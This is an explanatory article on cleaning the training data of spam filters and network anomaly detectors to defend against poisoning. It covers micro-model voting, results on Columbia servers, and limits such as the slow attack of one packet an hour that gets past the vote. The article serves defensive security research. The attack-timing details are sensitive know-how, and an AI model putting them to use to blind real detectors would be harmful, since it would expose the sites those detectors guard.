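# Cleaning the training data of spam filters and intrusion detectors that learn from untrusted sources

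## Detectors that learn from data an attacker can write

Data sanitization means removing suspect examples from a training set before training the final model. In the 2000s, computer security researchers developed several ways to do this for spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Spam filters separate unwanted email from legitimate email, which the field calls ham. Network intrusion detectors watch the traffic reaching a computer and raise an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Both learned from incoming mail and traffic. Anyone on the internet can send mail to a public address or data to a web server, so strangers wrote part of the training set, and some of them were hostile. Poisoning is placing examples in a training set to change what the trained model does.

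### Why the detectors trained on live data

The older kind of intrusion detector uses signatures, which are patterns that experts have written for known attacks. Programs such as Snort compare these patterns with each packet, the unit in which networks carry data. A signature can be written only after somebody has suffered the attack. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed modelling a system's normal use instead. She reasoned that exploiting a system involves abnormal use, so a program could flag departures from the model, including attacks that nobody has seen before. Such a program is called an anomaly detector. Researchers later extended the idea from single computers to networks. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) questions several assumptions they carried over, including that attacks are rare and look different from ordinary traffic,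 and that attack-free training data is available.

An anomaly detector needs a sample of normal traffic, and normal traffic varies a good deal from place to place and month to month. In *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, Wang and Stolfo recorded the traffic reaching one Columbia University web server for 45 hours in August 2003 and for 24 hours that September. A model trained on the August traffic flagged 1.3 percent of the September packets as anomalous, compared with 0.09 percent for a model trained on the September traffic itself. The main reason was that September fell in the application season, when people were uploading PDF files, which nobody had done in August. If a model of one server's traffic is out of date within a month, a model trained on another organisation's traffic is unlikely to do better. Gates and Taylor point out that even the meaning of "malicious"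 varies between sites, since a military site may forbid the file-sharing traffic that a university treats as routine.

Ready-made data did not help much either. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced a public set of simulated traffic in the late 1990s, but in *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues reported a growing consensus that researchers should ignore new results based on it. Real recordings contain private information, so organisations rarely share them. Columbia erased its 2003 recordings for that reason.

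That left each site to train on its own traffic, which someone would have to clean. Cretu and colleagues collected 500 hours of traffic from three hosts, about four million packets with content. In the 100 hours they kept for testing on the busiest host, 99 of roughly 775,000 packets belonged to attacks. At ten seconds per packet, one person would need some 11,000 hours, more than five working years, to label all three weeks of traffic.

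Spammers adapt to the filters that block them. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, describe how spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they began moving the sales pitch into an attached image. Filter makers added software that reads text in images, and spammers then covered the images with visual noise. A filter that stops learning misses newer spam, so its owner retrains it on recent mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, for instance every week, on all the mail its users have received.

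### Two kinds of learner

The filter in that study, SpamBayes, is a supervised learner, so every training message is labelled spam or ham. SpamBayes uses the labelled messages to estimate how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the evidence from the words in a new message to classify it as ham, spam or "unsure". The labels limit an attacker somewhat. Nelson and colleagues assume that attack messages always enter the training set labelled as spam, because they are spam.

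Unsupervised anomaly detectors learn without labels. They treat the training traffic as normal and score new packets by how much they differ from it. Two detectors from Columbia appear repeatedly in research on cleaning training data.

Payl, the detector that Wang and Stolfo introduced in 2004, looks at how often each byte value occurs. A byte can take 256 values. For each network service and each length of packet content, Payl computes the average relative frequency of every value, and its standard deviation, over the training packets. It then scores a new packet by a simplified form of a standard statistical distance:

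distance = sum over all 256 byte values of |x − m| / (s + α)

Here x is the frequency of a byte value in the new packet, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency in training, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A threshold of 256 allows each value to differ from its mean by about one standard deviation. Payl ignores the order of the bytes, so an attacker who knows a site's traffic can pad an exploit until its byte counts look ordinary.

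*Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, addresses that weakness by sliding a window of, say, five bytes along each training packet and storing every distinct sequence. A new packet's score is the fraction of its sequences that are missing from the store. Anagram does not count how often a sequence occurred, because most long sequences are rare and counts would add little. In 90 hours of web traffic, about a third of the distinct five-byte sequences appeared exactly once. The design assumes that a new exploit must include some byte sequences that the application has never received. On one set of web traffic with real worms added, the five-byte version detected every attack while flagging about 0.006 percent of harmless packets.

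### How one packet can blind a detector

Anagram's simplicity also makes it easy to see how a dirty training set does damage. Suppose an attack packet is 204 bytes long, so it contains 200 overlapping five-byte sequences. Of these, 80 are ordinary web-request text and 120 belong to the exploit. A detector trained on clean traffic has stored the 80 and none of the 120, so the packet scores 120/200, or 0.6. This is above the alert threshold of 0.4 that Cretu and colleagues used, so the detector raises an alert.

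If one copy of the same packet gets into the training traffic, Anagram stores all 200 sequences, and the next copy scores 0/200. If the attacker then changes the address from which the exploit downloads its payload, creating 20 new sequences, the score is 0.1, still far below the threshold. One copy does as much harm as a thousand because Anagram doesn't record how often it has seen each sequence.

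A detector trained on traffic that contains attacks can still appear to work. When Cretu and colleagues trained Anagram on unfiltered traffic, it flagged less than 0.1 percent of harmless packets on each of three hosts, a rate an administrator would probably welcome, but it detected none of the attacks. Making it more sensitive would have raised more false alarms without detecting more attacks, because the model had already learned the attacks as normal traffic.

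Payl averages over many packets, so one stray copy shifts its model much less. It still did badly on the same traffic, missing every attack on one host and catching 40 percent on another. On the third, it caught 64 percent but also flagged 64 percent of the harmless packets, which is no better than guessing.

An obvious remedy is to screen the training traffic for known attacks. Wang and colleagues ran theirs through Snort, then dropped any packet in which more than 5 percent of the sequences matched a store built from Snort's signatures and about 500 virus samples. They acknowledged that Anagram does not tolerate noisy training data and that nobody can clean large amounts of it by hand. Screening helps only against attacks the signatures cover, though, and anomaly detectors are used because signatures miss too many attacks. In experiments by Cretu and colleagues, knowledge from Snort signatures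 raised Anagram's detection rate from zero to between 17 and 20 percent.

### Accidental dirt and deliberate poisoning

Most of the attacks in these recordings were not aimed at the detectors. Wang and Stolfo did not know whether their Columbia traffic was clean. When they checked the packets that Payl had flagged, they found Code Red II, a worm that had been circulating since 2001, and attempts to overflow a server's memory with very long requests. Whoever released the worm wanted to break into web servers, and any harm to a detector that later trained on the recording was a side effect.

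A poisoner, by contrast, means to affect the learner. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed using "intrusion" for an attempt against a computer and "attack" for one against the learning system that guards it. Few others followed this usage. Cretu and colleagues write that any attack in the training data "poisons" the model, and they treat long-running attacks alike whether or not somebody injected them to blind the sensor. This is defensible, since a packet corrupts a model in the same way whatever its sender intended.

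A cleaning method that removes old worms from recorded traffic must be tested separately against deliberate poisoning, because accidental contamination follows patterns that an attacker can avoid. Cretu and colleagues assume that a worm will flare up and then fade as administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines, and that any specific attack will be rare beside legitimate traffic. They concede that both assumptions may fail while a fast worm is spreading or during a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. A cleaning method can exploit these patterns, but an adaptive attacker, who knows or guesses the defence and designs the poison to pass it, can send the same packet every hour for a month or make the poison resemble the data around it. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that continuous retraining makes slow attacks easier, because each small change to the model looks like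 ordinary drift.

Attackers seldom have much trouble getting poisoned messages into a spam filter's training set. Nelson and colleagues consider how an organisation might retrain its filter. If it trains on all incoming mail, the training set includes every message the attacker sends. If people label the mail by hand, they correctly label the attack messages as spam, but training on those messages still damages the filter. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

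### A taxonomy of attacks on learners

Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes in a 2006 paper. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the scheme more fully.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. Biggio and Roli observe that most people now call these poisoning and evasion. The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the detector, and an availability attack makes the detector block so many harmless things that it becomes useless. In 2006 the group defined availability more loosely, as so many errors of either kind that nobody can use the system. The third axis is specificity, which ranges from attacks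 that target one input to indiscriminate attacks, where any error will do. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, counts at least eight classes of attack, since the axes vary independently.

Sanitization concerns the causative half:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed attacks (integrity)** | Train the filter to pass one chosen spam message, or the detector to pass one chosen exploit | Train the filter to pass any one of many versions of a spam, or the detector to pass any one intrusion |
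| **False alarms (availability)** | Train the filter to block a competitor's bid for a contract | Train the filter to block so much ham that its user switches it off |

Barreno and colleagues give an example of the first cell. A spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at individual words cannot tell them apart. If it learns the harmless one as ham, it becomes more likely to accept the advertisement. False alarms can help a spammer just as much, because a user who stops using the filter sees all the spam.

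The scheme has lasted. Biggio and Roli describe later versions that add violations of privacy, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). For the early work on cleaning, the axes are mostly useful for seeing which cell an experiment tested, since success in one cell is weak evidence about another. Cretu and colleagues worked on missed attacks in network traffic, and Nelson and colleagues on false alarms in email.

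### Score, cut off, retrain

Barreno and colleagues name two general defences against causative attacks: removing the malicious data, and hardening the learning algorithm so that a small amount of bad data has little effect on what it learns. Removal methods score each training example for how suspect it is, drop those whose scores lie beyond a cut-off, and train the final model on the rest. Wang and Stolfo had already proposed a version of this in 2004, by training Payl on all the data, running it over that same data, removing the packets that lay unusually far from the model, and training it again.

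In every version, a loose cut-off leaves poisoned data in the training set, while a strict one removes rare but legitimate data, such as a department's first PDF uploads of the year. The final detector then raises false alarms on legitimate data like this.

The methods differ in how they score the data. Cretu and colleagues train many small detectors on short slices of the traffic and let them vote on each packet, which works if most of the slices are free of the attack. RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) trains a spam filter with and without a candidate message and measures the accuracy lost on held-out mail, meaning labelled messages kept out of training. It depends on those labels being right and on the held-out mail resembling the mail that the attacker wants to affect. Outlier removal scores an example by its distance from the rest of the data, so the rest has to be mostly clean and the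 poison has to lie some way from it. Of these methods, only RONI needs labels that somebody has checked. Checking labels is reasonable for a few dozen emails but impractical for four million packets, so the methods for network traffic rely instead on an assumption about how attacks are distributed in the data.

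## Voting by models trained on short slices of traffic

The voting method relies on attacks being brief. If a site trains a separate detector on every few hours of its traffic, most of the detectors will have been trained on data without a given worm and will flag it, while nearly all of them will recognise the ordinary requests that arrive all week. *Data Sanitization*, a short 2007 workshop paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, proposed cleaning training data by this kind of vote and reported results from one server. Cretu and colleagues published the full version the following year, with three servers and a closer study of the settings.

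### The procedure

The site cuts its training traffic into consecutive slices of g hours each. In the main experiments, 300 hours of traffic and a g of three hours gave 100 slices. The site then trains a fresh copy of its existing anomaly detector, such as Anagram or Payl, on each slice. These copies are called micro-models, and each learns what is normal on that server from only one slice.

Next, every micro-model tests every packet in the traffic that the site wants to clean. Let L(P, i) be the label that micro-model i gives to packet P, with 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. The packet's score is a weighted average of its labels:

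SCORE(P) = [w₁ · L(P, 1) + w₂ · L(P, 2) + … + w_N · L(P, N)] / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

In a plain vote, all the weights are equal, so the score is the share of micro-models that label the packet abnormal. In a weighted vote, each micro-model's weight is the number of packets in its slice, so a micro-model trained on a quiet night counts for less than one trained on a busy afternoon.

The site keeps a packet if its score is at most V, the voting threshold, and removes it otherwise. It trains the sanitized model, which will guard the server, on the packets it kept, and a second, abnormal model on the packets it removed. With Anagram, Cretu and colleagues deleted from the sanitized model any sequence that also appeared in the abnormal one, so that fragments of an exploit could not enter the model through an otherwise ordinary packet. Sites can also exchange abnormal models, which helps against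 attacks that last too long for one site's vote to catch.

A site can run the vote on the traffic that trained the micro-models or on a later batch. Cretu and colleagues used a later batch in their main experiments to test the worst case, a site that can't store weeks of raw traffic. Such a site can build the micro-models as packets pass through and keep only the models, which are far smaller than the traffic.

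The procedure needs only the detector's verdict on each packet, so it treats the detector as a black box. Cretu and colleagues expected it to work with a wide range of detectors but tested it only on Anagram and Payl.

The traffic must be divided by time. Bagging, a common way to combine models trained on different parts of the data, gives each model a random sample, which would spread an attack across many models. Suppose an attacker sends 30 copies of an exploit in one afternoon. Three-hour slices confine them to one or two micro-models. If the site instead divided its packets at random into 100 piles, about 26 piles would receive at least one copy, and one copy in the training data is enough to make Anagram miss the exploit.

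### How long an attack can last before it survives the vote

Let Np be the share of micro-models that a given attack has poisoned. Those micro-models learned the attack as normal traffic, so they label it 0. If all the others flag it, its score in a plain vote is 1 − Np. The site removes the attack when that score exceeds V, which means when 1 − Np > V, or equivalently:

1 − V > Np

With 100 slices and a threshold V of 0.35, an attack that appears in 5 slices poisons 5 micro-models. The other 95 flag it, so it scores 0.95 and is removed. An attack in 64 slices scores 0.36 and is still removed. At 65 slices, only 35 micro-models flag the attack, so its score equals V and it stays in the training set.

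Lowering V lets the vote remove attacks that appear in more of the slices. At V = 0.15, the attack would have to appear in 85 of the 100 slices to survive. But the same rule applies to harmless traffic, and plenty of that is intermittent. A form that people submit only during office hours might appear in 27 slices. If the micro-models from the other 73 flag it as abnormal, it scores 0.73 and is removed from the training data at either threshold. Content that 70 micro-models accept as normal is kept at V = 0.35 but removed at V = 0.15. These losses matter considerably less than they might because Anagram, at an alert threshold of 0.4, usually passes an unfamiliar request in a familiar format.

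Cretu and colleagues want to remove some harmless traffic from the training data, such as the random part of a web cookie. It will never recur, so storing it makes the model larger without describing the site any better. According to the workshop paper, though, losing rare but legitimate events may raise false alarms.

The inequality also assumes that every clean micro-model recognises the attack as abnormal. If only a share d of them do, the score falls to d × (1 − Np), and the site removes the attack only if Np < 1 − V/d. With V at 0.35 and d at 0.8, the limit drops from 65 slices to 56. If d is 0.35 or less, the attack survives even if it has poisoned no micro-models. Voting therefore can't make up for attacks that the underlying detector tends to miss, which matters more for Payl than for Anagram.

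In a weighted vote, Np must be the poisoned share of the total weight. If votes are weighted by packet count and the 30 busiest slices carry half of all packets, an attacker who poisons those 30 slices controls half the vote.

### Results on three university servers

The traffic came from three hosts in Columbia's computer science department, described in *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a doctoral thesis by the same first author under a later surname. The host www served the department's home page, with scripts such as a staff directory and a database of technical reports. Students' home pages were behind www1, and the third host, lists, ran the mailing lists.

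Cretu and colleagues trained the micro-models on the first 300 of the 500 hours, used the vote to clean the next 100 and trained the sanitized model on them, and tested on the last 100. They then repeated the experiment with the last two blocks swapped and averaged the results. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a detector trained on the uncleaned traffic, and the second is for one trained after the vote, with three-hour slices.

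| Server | Test packets (attacks among them) | Anagram, detection rate | Anagram, false positive rate | Payl, detection rate | Payl, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 775,000 (99) | 0 to 100% | 0.07 to 0.10% | 0 to 76.76% | 0.84 to 6.64% |
| www | 656,000 (70) | 0 to 100% | 0.01 to 0.34% | 40 to 61% | 6.02 to 10.43% |
| lists | 26,000 (81) | 0 to 100% | 0.04 to 0.10% | 64.19 to 86.54% | 64.14 to 2.40% |

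Average detection across the six combinations rose from 17 to 87 percent, which matches the fivefold improvement that Cretu and colleagues quote. Anagram's jump from detecting no attacks to detecting all of them would be expected from its design, because cleaning does little until it removes the last copy of an attack, and then restores detection at once.

Payl improved less because some of the attacks had byte counts close to those of the site's normal traffic, so cleaner training data could not help it tell the two apart.

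The false positive rate rose in five of the six combinations. The exception was Payl on lists, where the uncleaned model's profile for packets of length 161 was causing a great many false alarms. The vote labeled all the training packets of that length abnormal and removed them. The sanitized model therefore had no profile for length 161 and used the nearest one, for length 178, which happened to fit the harmless packets much better. The drop in false alarms is a real improvement, but it is partly due to luck.

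Even after cleaning, Anagram's low false positive rates produce far more false alerts than true ones, because attacks are so rare. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) lists neglect of this imbalance, the base rate fallacy, among ten common errors in the field. On www1, the workshop paper counts 99 true alerts and 776 false ones from sanitized Anagram in 100 hours, so about one alert in nine was real. On www, a false positive rate of 0.34 percent works out to some 2,200 false alerts for 70 real ones. For sanitized Payl on www1, the workshop paper counts 70,392 false alerts, while the stated rate of 6.64 percent would give about 51,000. One of the two figures must be wrong, but either is too many alerts for anyone to read through.

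Cretu and colleagues proposed sending every flagged packet to a "shadow" server rather than to a person. The shadow is a copy of the real server with extra instruments that detect when a request compromises it, and it is slower. If it takes 44 times as long as the real server and the detector flags a share f of harmless traffic, the average response time grows by a factor of (1 − f) + 44f. That factor is 1.04 for sanitized Anagram on www1, a delay few users would notice, and 3.86 for Payl. These estimates use published figures for two instrumentation systems and leave out the work of keeping the shadow's data in step with the real server's. A shadow also detects only the classes of attack that its instruments cover.

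The voting procedure discards far more than attacks. On www1, the abnormal model held about 2.3 million distinct byte sequences and the sanitized model about 1.2 million, so cleaning removed roughly two thirds of the distinct content on that server. Most of that content can't have been attacks, since the whole test period contained 99 attack packets. On the other two servers, the abnormal models were only about a seventh of the size of the sanitized ones.

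Cretu and colleagues identified only four attacks in the recordings, named mirela, cbac, nikon and criman, all on phpBB, a program for running web forums. The 250 attack packets in the three test sets are repeats of these four, so it is safer to read Anagram's 100 percent detection rate as four attacks out of four than as 250 out of 250. Ciocarlie cautions in bold type that all the rates apply only to the class of attacks observed in the data.

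Nobody could check the rest of the traffic either, so any unidentified attack counted as a harmless packet. If the sanitized model flagged the attack, its false positive rate rose slightly, and if it missed the attack, the miss did not show up in the results.

Cretu and colleagues also inserted known worms, including Code Red and Code Red II, into the traffic. Detectors trained on the sanitized data recognised every instance. This somewhat broadens the range of attacks tested, but each worm appeared in only a small fraction of the slices, as the method assumes.

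### Slice length, threshold and number of voters

The figures in the table also come from favourable settings. Cretu and colleagues used the values of V that gave the best detection, which lay between 0.15 and 0.45. Arp and colleagues call this biased parameter selection, because the final settings depend on data that should serve as an independent test. A site cleaning its traffic for the first time has no list of attacks to tune against. The more sensitive the results are to the settings, the more this tuning inflates them.

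Anagram's results on www1 were fairly insensitive to slice length and the voting threshold V. Of the slice lengths that Cretu and colleagues tried, three hours worked best across the whole range of V from 0.15 to 0.45. Longer slices, up to twelve hours, did equally well at V = 0.45 but worse at V = 0.15. Three hours was also best for Payl, with thresholds between 0.15 and 0.55. Weighted voting was slightly better than plain voting.

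Short slices confine an attack to fewer micro-models, but a micro-model trained on too little traffic flags ordinary packets as anomalous. Longer slices produce fewer micro-models, which are also more alike. With 100-hour slices, the 300 hours yield three micro-models, so an unweighted vote can only give a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The published accounts are less clear about whether one value of V suits every server. Cretu and colleagues write that the best values appear to be the same at all three sites, but they also report that the best case for www and lists was at V = 0.01, the lowest value they tried. With 100 equal votes, that setting removes any packet that at least two micro-models flag. Ciocarlie's thesis says only that the best values were close. A later automatic procedure set V to 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists, so copying another site's threshold would be unwise.

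*STAND* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007), a technical report that preceded the full paper, gives exact figures for voting with fewer micro-models. The researchers ran Anagram on www1 with weighted voting and V = 0.45, using only some of the 100 micro-models and starting from a random point in the recording.

| Micro-models in the vote | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 100% |
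| 75 | 0.12% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.16% | 91.91% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.32% | 100% |

False alarms roughly tripled when the number of voters fell from 100 to 10, because a shorter stretch of traffic contains fewer of the site's normal variations. Oddly, detection dipped with 25 voters but was perfect with 10. Ciocarlie attributes such variation to the random starting point, since a small group of micro-models may happen to include a run of poisoned ones.

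With a single micro-model, the final detector flagged almost everything. A likely reason is the rule that deletes from Anagram's sanitized model every byte sequence found in the abnormal one. A micro-model trained on three hours of traffic may reject many ordinary packets, and the rule then deletes the common sequences those packets contain. The 100 percent detection rate in that row doesn't show that the detector can tell attacks from harmless traffic, because a detector that flags 99 percent of harmless packets would flag nearly any attack too.

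The detector's own alert threshold interacts with V. Raising Anagram's threshold makes the micro-models flag fewer packets, so more traffic stays in the training set and the sanitized model produces fewer false alarms. Cretu and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and found that raising the threshold too far also reduced detection.

### Choosing the settings without labelled attacks

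*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) describes how to set both the slice length and V using only the unlabelled training traffic.

A slice should be just long enough for its micro-model to have met most of what is ordinary at that time. To find this point, the procedure reads the traffic in ten-minute windows. For each window it computes

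L = r / N

where r is the number of distinct five-byte sequences that appear for the first time in that window, and N is the number of distinct sequences seen since the slice began. The ratio starts high and falls as new content becomes scarce. The procedure fits a straight line to the last ten values. When the line is nearly flat (a slope within 0.01 of zero) and the values vary little (a standard deviation below 0.1), it closes the slice and starts another. On www1 the slices averaged 2 hours and 22 minutes, and on lists 2 hours and 20 minutes. Both are a little shorter than the three hours chosen by hand.

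For the threshold, let P(V) be the number of packets that the vote would keep at threshold V. On www1 this was at least 98 percent of all packets at every threshold, because the micro-models agree about most traffic. The procedure sets aside the packets that every micro-model accepts and rescales the rest:

p(V) = [P(V) − P(0)] / [P(1) − P(0)]

p(V) is the share of disputed packets that the site would keep, and it rises from 0 to 1 as V does. The procedure selects the V at which p(V) − V is largest, that is, the lowest threshold that still keeps most of the disputed packets. Suppose that 80 percent of them score 0.35 or less, and that raising V to 0.45 would keep only another 3 percent. The difference is 0.45 at the first threshold and 0.38 at the second, so the procedure selects 0.35 over 0.45.

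The height of that maximum is also useful. If the scores of disputed packets are spread evenly, p(V) − V stays near zero throughout, and no threshold separates ordinary packets from strange ones. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest reporting this to the user as a sign that the slices are badly chosen or that the detector is too insensitive. A high maximum shows only that the disputed packets fall into two groups, and the strange group may consist largely of cookies and other harmless oddities.

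On lists, the fully automatic settings matched the hand-tuned ones, with 100 percent detection and 0.10 percent false positives. On www1, detection fell from 100 to 92.92 percent and false positives rose from 0.10 to 0.16 percent. When Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues kept the three-hour slices and automated only the threshold, detection on www1 stayed at 100 percent, so the drop in detection came from the automatically chosen slice lengths.

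The 93 percent is a better guide than the 100 percent to what a new site might expect, because no known attack influenced the choice of slice length or threshold. The test was still not fully independent, because Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues chose the cut-offs for slope and variation while experimenting and reused the same recordings and four attacks.

### Keeping the models up to date

A sanitized model goes out of date, so Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues updated theirs continuously. They kept 25 micro-models, covering about 75 hours of traffic. Each time a new one was ready, they dropped the oldest, repeated the vote and trained a new sanitized model. In this version the micro-models voted on their own slices, so the site needed no second batch of traffic. One update for www1 took a little over six minutes on a four-core computer, and updates were two or three hours apart.

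Over the original 500 hours, the updates barely changed the false alarm rate on www1 and raised detection from 94.68 to 98.37 percent. On lists, every attack was already detected, and the false positive rate doubled from 0.13 to 0.26 percent. The benefit appeared when Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues tested traffic recorded at the same site months later. Both versions flagged more traffic at first, but the updated models' alert rate then fell back below 1 percent, while the original model kept flagging about 7 percent.

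During these tests, the alert rate on www1 reached 30 percent in a few slices, with or without updates. Binary media files caused this because their bytes look almost random in Anagram's analysis. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues recommend sending such files to a specialised detector instead.

Ciocarlie also tried using the web server's replies as rough labels. Requests that received an error page, such as "File Not Found", went into the data for the abnormal model without a vote. In a trial on about 85 hours of www1 traffic, this cut false alerts from 181 to 120. The replies are unreliable for identifying attacks, since a server may answer normally after a successful break-in and return an error to an exploit that does not affect it.

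Longer use on live servers revealed a different problem, the number of alerts that someone had to examine. In *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues ran Anagram with the voting procedure and its automatic settings on eleven weeks of traffic to university web servers in late 2010. They examined only the text that users submit as part of a web address, after removing digits and converting letters to lower case. Working alone, the Columbia server's detector still produced about 83 new distinct alerts a day. They could not measure what share of attacks it caught, because nobody knew how many attacks the traffic contained.

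For some periods they found the abnormal model empty. The micro-models had apparently become so alike that they voted to accept everything, so any attacks in that traffic went into the model of normal behaviour.

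## Attacks that last through the whole training period

The vote on training traffic fails when an attack appears in so many slices that most micro-models learn it as normal. Cretu and colleagues tested the extreme case by inserting a packet of mirela, one of the four forum attacks in their recordings, into every slice and into the batch of traffic that the vote was to clean. With Anagram, three-hour slices and a voting threshold V of 0.35, detection fell from 100 percent to 29.29 percent on www1, 38.27 percent on www and 35.80 percent on lists.

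The false positive rate fell from 0.13 to 0.10 percent on www1 and stayed the same on the other two servers, so an administrator watching the alerts would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

The detector still caught some attacks because the test traffic also contained the other three. But poisoning with mirela made it miss some of those too. In a later experiment, Cretu and colleagues poisoned each server with each of the four attacks in turn. On each of the three servers, the detector missed about half of the attacks on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if each attack had hidden only its own packets. All four attacks target the same forum program, and they probably share enough byte sequences that poisoning with one can hide another. An attacker could therefore poison the detector with one exploit and break in with a related one.

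### Sixty-five packets in eight days

This attack needs very little traffic, but the attacker has to spread it over several days. One copy is enough to poison an Anagram micro-model, and at V = 0.35 an attack survives an unweighted vote once it has poisoned 65 out of 100 micro-models. The attacker therefore needs one packet in each of 65 slices, over about eight days, and one more in the batch being cleaned. Ten thousand copies sent in one afternoon would fail because they would poison too few micro-models. Sending one packet per slice adds about 33 packets to a 100-hour period in which www1 received about 775,000.

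The attacker doesn't need to know where the slices begin and end, because one packet an hour will reach every three-hour slice. Lowering V hardly helps, because even at V = 0.02, roughly the value the automatic procedure chose for lists, the attack must appear in 98 slices out of 100, and hourly packets appear in all of them.

Payl is harder to poison with single copies of an exploit. But it keeps separate averages for each packet length, so a few copies might be enough if the server rarely receives packets of the exploit's length. Cretu and colleagues ran the long-lasting attack only against Anagram.

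Ciocarlie reasons that an attacker who knows nothing about the slices would have to send the attack "as often as possible", so a site working alone could pick training packets at random and pass them to its shadow server, the instrumented copy that detects break-ins. If the shadow server finds an attack, the site rebuilds its micro-models without similar packets. She suggests keeping the proportion of packets sampled about as small as the detector's false positive rate. That would work against an attack sent in large numbers, but would probably miss one sent once an hour. If the site samples 0.1 percent of its packets, the chance of picking any of the 300 copies sent over 300 hours is about one in four.

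Ciocarlie recommends active learning against an attacker who knows the settings and sends the exploit at the same rate as normal traffic. In active learning, the learning program gets labels only for the examples that are hardest for it to classify. The shadow server would supply these labels. She did not test either idea.

### Exploits that change with every copy

Attackers often use polymorphic code, which a program rewrites for each copy so that no two copies look alike. This defeats signatures, and Cretu and colleagues tested whether it also defeats the vote. They used the program CLET to generate 2,100 versions of shellcode, the part of an exploit that runs on the victim's machine. They put 20 versions into each of the 100 slices and the remaining 100 versions into the traffic to be cleaned.

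Every micro-model flagged all 100 of those versions. On average, 82 percent of a version's byte sequences were new to the micro-models, about twice the alert threshold of 40 percent. Each micro-model had learned 20 versions as normal, but those 20 had little in common with the next version. After the vote, the sanitized model performed exactly as it did when the training traffic contained no shellcode.

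The result makes sense, but it is weak evidence about a deliberate poisoner, who wants the micro-models to recognise the packet later and so has a reason to keep it the same. The test also used shellcode from only one program. A complete exploit usually has a fixed part as well, such as the request that triggers the flaw. If that part supplies more than 60 percent of the packet's sequences, micro-models that have learned it will accept every version of the packet.

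### Exchanging abnormal models

Cretu and colleagues' main defense against long-lasting attacks is cooperation between sites. If a site received the same exploit only briefly, the vote there will have removed it from the training data. That site's abnormal model is trained on the removed packets, so it contains the exploit. If the sites exchange abnormal models, the poisoned site can use the other sites' models to clean its own data again. The sites do not exchange models of normal traffic, because normal traffic differs from site to site.

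A site can apply another site's abnormal model in two ways. In direct differencing, it deletes from its sanitized model everything that also appears in the abnormal model. For Anagram, this means deleting the byte sequences that both models contain.

Indirect differencing re-examines the packets, which makes it slower but also suits detectors whose models cannot be subtracted from one another. The site takes the traffic it cleaned earlier, selects the packets that its sanitized model accepts, and tests each one against every abnormal model it has received. If any abnormal model recognises a packet, the site moves that packet to the abnormal data. It then trains a new model on the remaining packets. Cretu and colleagues counted a packet as recognised if at least 40 percent of its sequences appeared in the abnormal model.

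In the earlier example, an exploit packet has 200 sequences, 80 of which are ordinary web-request text. A partner's abnormal model may contain all 200. If it does, direct differencing deletes the 80 ordinary sequences along with the exploit, and the detector begins to treat harmless requests that use them as abnormal. Indirect differencing discards the packet, but the 80 sequences remain in the model because thousands of harmless packets also contain them.

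Cretu and colleagues compared the methods by poisoning one server at a time and giving it the other two servers' abnormal models, which had caught the attack. The table shows results averaged over the four attacks. Both methods brought detection back to 100 percent on every server.

| Server | Detection when poisoned | False positives when poisoned | False positives after direct | False positives after indirect | Time, direct | Time, indirect |
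|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 44.94% | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.10% | 14 seconds | 33 minutes |
| www | 51.78% | 0.27% | 0.71% | 0.26% | 26 seconds | 29 minutes |
| lists | 47.53% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.10% | 17 seconds | 11 minutes |

Ciocarlie's thesis gives somewhat different false positive rates for the same experiment, such as 0.16 percent on lists after direct differencing, but the methods rank in the same order. The sizes of the models explain why direct and indirect differencing give different rates. On www1, direct differencing deleted about 65,000 of 1.16 million byte sequences, while indirect differencing deleted 231, roughly what one packet holds. On lists, where the model is much smaller, direct differencing deleted 15 percent of the model. Avoiding such losses seems worth half an hour of computing, unless an attack is under way and the site needs a working detector at once.

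The 100 percent detection rate is largely a result of the experiment's design, because Cretu and colleagues made sure that the other two servers had the attack in their abnormal models. They expect the same in practice if enough sites take part, because some will have received the attack without learning to treat it as normal. That is plausible for a worm that spreads everywhere, but much less so for an exploit sent to only one site, because no other site would have it in an abnormal model to share.

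### Dishonest partners and simultaneous attacks

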